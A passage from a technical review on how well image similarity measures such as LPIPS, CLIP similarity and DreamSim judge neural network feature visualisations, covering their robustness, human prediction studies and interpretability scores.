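Their remedy, E-LPIPS, applies the same random shift, flip, recolouring and shrinking to both images, computes LPIPS, and averages the result over many repetitions. This reduced the largest distance from 3.1 to 0.6 times the average without reducing agreement with people. But in the shift tests on 256-pixel images, E-LPIPS reversed 5.8 per cent of its rankings at every shift from 1 to 3 pixels, about twice the rate of plain LPIPS at 1 pixel. Since the rate doesn't grow with the shift, the reversals may come from the measure's own randomness. Kettunen and colleagues recommend at least 300 repetitions for a precise score.

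Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, wanted a guarantee. They built an encoder f whose output can never move farther than its input does, and scaled every embedding to length 1. The distance between two images is d(x, y) = 1 − f(x)·f(y). If x changes by δ, the dot product changes by at most the movement of f(x), so

|d(x + δ, y) − d(x, y)| ≤ ‖δ‖,

where ‖δ‖ is the square root of the summed squared changes over all pixel values. By the same reasoning, a ranking of images y₀ and y₁ is safe as long as ‖δ‖ stays below the gap between their distances divided by ‖f(y₀) − f(y₁)‖.

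In practice, the guarantee covers only very small changes. If the two distances are 0.3 and 0.4 and the embeddings of y₀ and y₁ are 0.5 apart, the safe limit is 0.2. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and changing each by one level out of 255 gives a ‖δ‖ of about 1.5, well above that limit. The 32.8 per cent in the table is a better guide to how LipSim behaves under a realistic disturbance.

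These worst cases overstate the danger, because nobody visualising a unit sets out to mislead the scoring network. But the optimiser searches for patterns that excite a network, and patterns made for one network can affect another. Ghildyal and Liu took 2,726 images they had warped slightly to mislead LPIPS with AlexNet, added a further perturbation, and scored them with other measures. Of the rankings that had matched people's, 43 per cent reversed for LPIPS with VGG, 26 per cent for SSIM and 12 per cent for MSE. Using a different scoring network therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it.

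### Clear differences that CLIP misses

CLIP similarity can also fail on ordinary photographs. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search of ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics for "CLIP-blind pairs", which are pairs of images whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.95 under CLIP (ViT-L/14) but below 0.6 under DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions.

Nobody altered these photographs to mislead CLIP, so they are better evidence about normal use than perturbed images are. But the search selects pairs on which two encoders disagree, so it doesn't measure how common such pairs are. It also misses any visible difference that DINOv2 doesn't detect. For visualisations, it is useful to compute a second similarity with an encoder trained only on images and to look at any pair on which the two similarities disagree sharply.

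Written words can outweigh everything else in a picture when CLIP embeds it. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the photograph as an iPod. The embeddings of the candidate descriptions stayed the same, so the label must have changed the photograph's embedding, which would also change its similarity to other images. A target photograph that contains a sign or caption is therefore a poor choice for CLIP similarity, because a visualisation could match the subject well but score low because it lacks the words.

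### Images built to match an embedding

Researchers can also start from the embedding and look for an image to fit it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes how Sabour and colleagues did this with the inner layers of a classifier. They took a source image x and a target image t of another class, and searched for a new image x′ that minimised

‖f_l(x′) − f_l(t)‖²,

where f_l is the list of activations at layer l, while no pixel of x′ could differ from x by more than a small limit. The result looked like x and had activations like those of t. When Sabour and colleagues turned the activations back into a picture, the picture resembled t.

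Croce and colleagues removed the limit and started from a plain grey image. They adjusted it to maximise the cosine similarity between its CLIP embedding and that of a photograph, and the result looked like noise. With the robust version of CLIP, the same procedure produced a recognisable image of the photograph's subject.

This procedure is a feature visualisation without regularisation. If v is the target's embedding, scaled to length 1, and g(x) is the normalised embedding of image x, then maximising v · g(x) maximises CLIP similarity to the target. A researcher who visualised the direction v and scored the result with the same CLIP network would be reporting the quantity that the optimiser had just maximised, and could get a high score for noise. The penguin experiment avoided this particular circularity by using two versions of CLIP.

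Metamers are physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent, a term that *MAME* applies to both people and artificial networks. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) uses metamers to compare the two and concludes that their invariances diverge. This divergence is the main difficulty for an embedding score. Every useful measure has to ignore some differences, such as the exact position of each spot on a Dalmatian, but a network may also ignore differences that people consider important.

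For a very small change δ to an image's 150,528 values, CLIP's ViT-B/16 embedding changes by approximately J · δ, where J is a table of slopes with 512 rows and 150,528 columns. Because J has only 512 rows, at least 150,016 independent directions of change leave the embedding the same to a first approximation. The calculation doesn't show what those changes look like, and many may be harmless.

LPIPS compares more activations than there are pixel values, so the same count doesn't apply. Ding and colleagues report that most of the 15 or more measures in an earlier study failed when an optimiser used them to recover a known reference image, and that LPIPS with VGG was one of two neural measures that succeeded. LPIPS can still stay almost constant when an image changes in some directions. Kettunen and colleagues estimated that, for equally small changes, LPIPS reacts about 112 million times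 as strongly in its most sensitive direction as in its least sensitive one. For E-LPIPS, the ratio was about 25,600.

### Changes and measures side by side

In the table, "strong" and "weak" describe how far the score moves, and "wrong" means the result can contradict what people plainly see. A dash means that neither a formula nor one of these experiments gives an answer for that combination. SSIM here is the usual greyscale version.

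| Change | MSE | SSIM | LPIPS with AlexNet | CLIP similarity | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of 3 pixels | strong | strong | weak | – | Ghildyal and Liu (2022) |
| Object moved across the frame | strong | strong | strong | – | formulas |
| Same texture, rearranged | wrong | wrong | strong | – | formulas; Ding and colleagues |
| Same outline and brightness, different subject | weak | weak | – | strong | dark-object example; Herzog and Wang |
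| Different colour, same brightness | strong | none | strong | weak | formulas; Hammou and colleagues; Fu and colleagues |
| Faint, fine grain | weak | strong | weak on busy texture | – | Hammou and colleagues |
| Invisible change computed to mislead | weak | wrong | wrong | wrong | Ghildyal and Liu (2023); Croce and colleagues |
| Small written label | weak | weak | weak | wrong | averaging over positions; Goh and colleagues |

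## Whether resemblance scores track what a visualisation explains

Researchers can judge a feature visualisation on resemblance (whether it looks like its target image), readability (whether a person can tell from it what the unit responds to) and faithfulness (whether the unit does respond to that in photographs). MSE, SSIM, LPIPS and CLIP image similarity address only resemblance.

Resemblance, readability and faithfulness can vary independently. A viewer could probably name the dog in the visualisation of the altered wolf spider unit, although the unit's responses to photographs hardly changed. A visualisation full of feathers, by contrast, may be readable and faithful yet score poorly against any particular photograph of a feather.

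### How a high score can be uninformative

A resemblance score depends only on the visualisation and the target image, not on how the unit responds to photographs. Two units with the same visualisation therefore get the same score against a given target, even if they respond to entirely different photographs.

Such units are easy to construct. Suppose a network contains a detector g that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images, and uses it to switch between two other units, a and b:

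f(x) = g(x) · a(x) + (1 − g(x)) · b(x).

A unit f can be built to equal a, a wolf spider detector, on photographs and b, a Dalmatian detector, on images that look synthetic. Optimisation starts from noise, so the gradient comes from b for as long as the image looks synthetic. The visualisation of f then shows a Dalmatian and scores well against a Dalmatian target. Replacing a with a teapot detector would change how f responds to photographs but would not change the score.

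Geirhos and colleagues built circuits that make a network's visualisations show arbitrary patterns unconnected to how the network behaves on natural images. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the network, feature visualisation can reliably explain only a very small set of functions. The intuition is that a visualisation shows where a function peaks, and one can infer little about the function's values elsewhere from the peak alone.

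Ordinary networks don't have a deliberately added switch, so resemblance, readability and faithfulness may still be correlated in them. Most of the evidence on whether they are comes from experiments with people.

### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

Someone who has learned what a unit responds to should be able to predict its response to new photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on the classifier GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine reference images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then judged which of two new photographs activated it more. The reference images were either feature visualisations, made with Olah and colleagues' method, or photographs. To make the task as easy as possible, the two new photographs came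 from opposite extremes of the unit's responses.

This task tests readability and faithfulness together. If people do badly, the result doesn't show which of the two is missing.

People chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with visualisations and 92 per cent with photographs. When they were right, they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and felt certain more often. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference. Testing only units whose visualisations look especially clear made no significant difference either, which suggests that the published examples aren't much more informative than random ones.

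Photographs have an advantage in this task because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation should show how a unit behaves on natural inputs, so natural test images are the right choice. That is a good answer on the question of faithfulness. But visualisations may do worse because they misrepresent the unit, or only because people find it hard to match a synthetic texture to a photograph.

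Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tried a task that ought to suit visualisations better, because it depends on which part of a photograph causes the response. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, and covered a different part of each with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. There were five groups of 50 people, and each group saw a different kind of reference image, or none.

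The visualisations barely helped people, who got 67 per cent right with them, 66 to 67 per cent with other reference images and 60 per cent with none. Two simple rules reached 63 per cent without any reference images: picking the copy that left more of the main object visible, and picking the copy whose square covered the less varied region. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

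*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, provides a name for the relevant quantity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines explanation utility as

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

For visualisations in the covering task, the utility is 67 − 60 = 7 percentage points. The two rates have margins of 4 and 3 points and come from separate groups, so the margin on the difference is about 5 points. In the first task, people without reference images performed close to chance, so the utility was around 30 points for visualisations and 40 for photographs.

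*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the first task to 767 units from nine networks. Photographs were more helpful than visualisations in every network. Visualisations from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial perturbations were substantially more helpful than those from the ordinary version, but still far less helpful than photographs.

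They also made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. They replaced the most extreme photographs with ones from about the 99th percentile of the unit's responses and similarly less extreme ones from the other end. When the reference images were visualisations, people's accuracy fell close to chance. A person can therefore recognise the photographs that activate a unit most and still know little about how it responds to others.

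| Study and task | Correct with visualisations (%) | Correct with photographs (%) | Correct with no references (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, 10 people | 82 | 92 | close to 50 |
| Borowski and colleagues, 23 other people | 72 | 91 | – |
| The same 23 people, one reference image | 64 | 73 | – |
| Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), covered photographs | 67 | 66–67 | 60 |
| Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), extreme photographs | lower in all nine networks | about 80 | – |
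| Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), less extreme photographs | close to 50 | well below the easier task | – |

### Replacing the participants with a similarity measure

In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that running such experiments on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes a simple way for a program to take the same test by comparing images. The program compares each of the two new photographs with the unit's nine most activating images and chooses the photograph with the highest similarity to any one of them. These nine images are photographs because people had consistently done worse with visualisations.

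Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed this into the machine interpretability score (MIS). They measure similarity with DreamSim, Fu and colleagues' combination of embeddings trained on human choices. Let E⁺ be the nine reference images that activate the unit strongly and E⁻ the nine that activate it weakly. For a new photograph q, the program averages its similarity to each set and takes the difference:

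Δ(q) = average similarity to E⁺ − average similarity to E⁻.

If q⁺ is the photograph that activates the unit more and q⁻ is the other, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

p = σ( α · [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)] ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The MIS is the average of p over 20 such pairs. The constant α sets the program's confidence. Zimmermann and colleagues obtained a value of 0.16 by fitting α to 5 per cent of the units with human scores.

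That value doesn't work in the formula as printed. Each Δ is a difference between two average cosines, so the bracket can't exceed 4 and p can't exceed 0.65. Yet some reported averages of p are 0.99. Presumably the program divides by 0.16 instead. Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.50 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, and q⁻ has 0.32 and 0.40. The differences are 0.20 and −0.08, so the bracket is 0.28. Dividing by 0.16 gives 1.75, and p is about 0.85.

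The MIS correlated with people's success rates at 0.80 across the units from the 2023 study. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that noise in the human scores limits this correlation to about 0.82. Each unit's human score is an average of about 30 answers, so a unit with a true success rate of 80 per cent would have a standard error of about 7 points.

They also used the MIS to make predictions for units that nobody had tested. In each of two networks, they picked the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest, then gave the task to 236 people. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation in the new data was 0.85, although selecting extreme units tends to raise a correlation.

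The correlation across units dropped to about 0.5 when LPIPS (AlexNet) replaced DreamSim, and to 0.70 with DISTS. Squaring the correlations shows that DreamSim accounts for 64 per cent of the variation between units and LPIPS for about 25 per cent. But when the scores were averaged over all the tested units in each network, all three measures correlated with people's results at 0.98 or 0.99. Errors on single units largely cancel in an average, so a measure can rank networks well even if it predicts results for single units poorly.

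This is the strongest case for automated similarity measures in interpretability, because a measure predicted how people would do before they took the test. There is similar evidence in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which compares computed ratings of the clarity and similarity of a unit's example images with people's judgements, and reports that the computed ratings were often more reliable than those of individual participants.

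The MIS results are much weaker support for scoring a visualisation against a target image, because nearly all of them compare photographs with photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the comparison with feature visualisations as the references and found a correlation of 0.95. But that was only for averages over whole networks, and even LPIPS does well at that level with photographs. They didn't report how well the MIS predicts people's success with the visualisations of single units, and they didn't try MSE, SSIM or CLIP similarity alone.

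The MIS also uses the unit's activations, which a resemblance score does not have. The program chooses the new photographs by running them through the network and recording how strongly the unit activates. DreamSim then only has to work out which photograph goes with which references, and this task could not be set up without the recorded activations.

A high MIS doesn't mean that a unit has learned anything interesting. An untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, and its example images suggest that many of its units depend on colour. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that researchers who optimise networks for the MIS might get high scores from networks that people still don't understand.

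### Recovering a planted trigger

The planted triggers in Casper and colleagues' study provide a better link between an image and the network's behaviour. To plant a patch such as the smiley emoji, Casper and colleagues pasted it into one training image in 3,000 and gave those images the wrong label. For everyday objects such as forks, they relabelled photographs that already contained the object, about one image in 1,500. The network's accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points. The smiley nearly always produced the wrong answer, so anyone who recognised a smiley in the visualisation had found a real cause of the network's response.

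In this setting, a visualisation's resemblance to the planted smiley supports its faithfulness, because the researchers have independently confirmed that the smiley changes the network's answers on photographs. The same LPIPS or CLIP score against the Dalmatian target doesn't provide this support, because there is no such confirmation for that target.

A poor match is harder to interpret. Casper and colleagues visualised the output unit for the wrong class, such as bullfrog, but that unit presumably still responds to frogs. A visualisation of a frog would fail the test even though it was faithful to the unit. The researchers also visualised ten units in the layer before the output, choosing those that raised the wrong class's output most when their activations were doubled one at a time. For every method, they made 100 images and used the ten that best met the optimisation objective.

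People identified the triggers more reliably than CLIP did, so a failed CLIP match is weak evidence that a visualisation is unreadable. Replacing the participants with CLIP could also change which visualisation method scores best.

Casper and colleagues also warn that even when people can recognise something in a synthetic image, the network may be responding to a hidden pattern in it. A picture that clearly shows a fork could activate a unit through fine texture that no viewer notices. Pasting a real fork into ordinary photographs would test whether the fork itself activates the unit, which a higher similarity score would not show.

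### How researchers evaluate newer visualisation methods

Planted triggers are rare, so developers of new methods usually rely on other evidence. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), which introduced MACO, uses three scores:

- Plausibility is the distance between a visualisation of a class and the nearest photographs of that class, measured in the intermediate layers of the network being explained.
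- FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares a whole set of visualisations with a whole set of photographs.
- Transferability measures whether six other classifiers respond to the visualisation in a consistent way.

FID describes each set by the average m of its embeddings and a table Σ of their variances and covariances. The distance is

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ ),

where Tr adds up the entries on the table's diagonal. If every visualisation of a dog looked like the same good photograph, each could have a short distance to its nearest neighbour, but the FID would be high because real photographs of dogs vary much more.

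*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which repeats this evaluation, reports that MACO beat Olah and colleagues' Fourier method on every score tested. Part of that advantage may come from MACO's design, which fixes the strength of each wave at values typical of photographs. This should bring its images closer to photographs whatever the unit responds to. Transferability is harder to explain this way, since an image can look natural without belonging to the right class. But a high transferability score shows that several classifiers assign the image to the same class, and they may all be responding to the same cue, such as grass.

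Görgün and colleagues' method, VITAL, also uses real photographs. It adjusts a visualisation until the distribution of its activations matches that of the photographs, pairing the activations by rank. The network being explained classified the resulting images more accurately than MACO's. CLIP, which was not used to make the images, classified VITAL's far more accurately than those from any of the other methods.

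VITAL's two user studies test readability more directly. For units that stand for a class, people described what the visualisations showed in their own words and rated how well the images fitted a given label. For hidden units, which have no label, people compared the visualisations with photographs that activate the unit. They found VITAL's images more interpretable in both settings. The hidden-unit test is more useful for judging faithfulness, because the photographs are selected by the unit's own responses. But a match with the photographs that activate a unit most doesn't show that people could predict how it responds to other photographs.

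A 2026 method called EnergyDPS has similar support. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, four people and two AI models (GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite) judged visualisations of 100 randomly chosen features. For each feature and method, they saw four unlabelled images, wrote a short description of what the images had in common, and rated their clarity from 1 to 4. The people and both models rated EnergyDPS higher than MACO and another method, DiffExplainer.

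The study also measured how far the descriptions agreed. It converted each description into a CLIP text embedding tᵢ and computed the weighted variance

V = Σ wᵢ ‖tᵢ − t̄‖² / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the rater's clarity score and t̄ is the weighted average embedding. A low V means that the raters wrote similar things. The weighting gives a confused rater less influence, since a rating of 1 counts a quarter as much as a rating of 4. Agreement is still only a test of readability. Six raters shown a visualisation of the switched unit f would all write "Dalmatian", and V would be close to zero.

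### Whether networks process visualisations like photographs

The switch in f was deliberate, but something similar may happen in ordinary networks. If a visualisation of a class activates the final unit for the same reasons as photographs of that class do, the activations in earlier layers should be similar too. Geirhos and colleagues propose comparing these activations as a sanity check for visualisations. They found that a standard, unaltered network processed visualisations very differently from natural images. A visualisation may therefore reach a high activation through different intermediate activations than photographs do, in which case it poorly explains how the network handles photographs.

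This argument might also apply to the scoring networks, but that is an inference, because Geirhos and colleagues measured what happens in the network being explained. AlexNet and most versions of CLIP learned mainly from photographs or ordinary web images, and a visualisation is unlike most of these. If it produces unusual activations in AlexNet, LPIPS could overstate its distance from a photograph of the same subject. Unusual activations in CLIP could also change the CLIP similarity score.

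The effect is likely to be smaller in a scoring network. Optimisation searches for whatever excites the network being explained, including patterns that excite only that network. It doesn't target AlexNet or CLIP unless one of them is the network being explained. Zhang and colleagues also fitted the LPIPS weights to patches that included flawed neural network output, so LPIPS wasn't calibrated only on clean photographs.

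The available measurements suggest that the problem is real but limited. CLIP recognised the right class in far fewer DeepInversion images than photographs, perhaps because the images differ from those it was trained on or because they don't show the class well. But VITAL's images did well with both CLIP and people. The MIS, which uses DreamSim and so includes CLIP among its networks, also tracked people's average success with visualisations. These results would be unlikely if scoring networks responded to visualisations more or less at random.

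Repeating Geirhos and colleagues' comparison inside AlexNet and CLIP would help settle this. A researcher could take visualisations that people reliably recognise and check, at each layer, whether their activations are closer to those of photographs of the same subject than to those of other photographs. Until then, comparing the scores of two visualisations made by the same method seems safer than comparing a visualisation's score with a photograph's, because any effect of the synthetic style would apply to both visualisations.

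Human judgements of these images partly address the worry about unusual processing. Participants can recognise a wheel without AlexNet, and their 82 per cent success rate shows that visualisations can carry information about a unit. But the visualisation of f would mislead a person in the same way as CLIP. The person would easily recognise a Dalmatian and see nothing to suggest that the unit responds to spiders.

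### Checking the unit's own photographs

The photographs that most activate the unit would reveal the problem, because they would show spiders while the visualisation shows a dog. This evidence is easy to collect, but no resemblance score includes it.

A researcher can also put a number on the result. Suppose that the visualisation suggests Dalmatians. The researcher collects photographs with and without Dalmatians, records the unit's activation for each, and computes

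P( activation with a Dalmatian > activation without one ),

using every possible pair of one photograph from each group. A value of 0.5 means that the presence of a Dalmatian doesn't help to predict which activation is higher, and 1 means that it always does. For the altered wolf spider unit, this value should be about the same as before the alteration, even if the CLIP similarity to the Dalmatian target has risen sharply. Using a broad range of photographs also avoids relying only on the extremes, where people did well in the 2023 experiment before failing on slightly less extreme examples.

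Photographs can mislead, as Olah and colleagues pointed out, because a unit that responds to grass may look like a unit for the animals standing on it. Choosing pairs with similar backgrounds reduces this problem. The researcher can also cover the animal and then the grass, as in the 2021 experiment, and record how much the activation falls each time.
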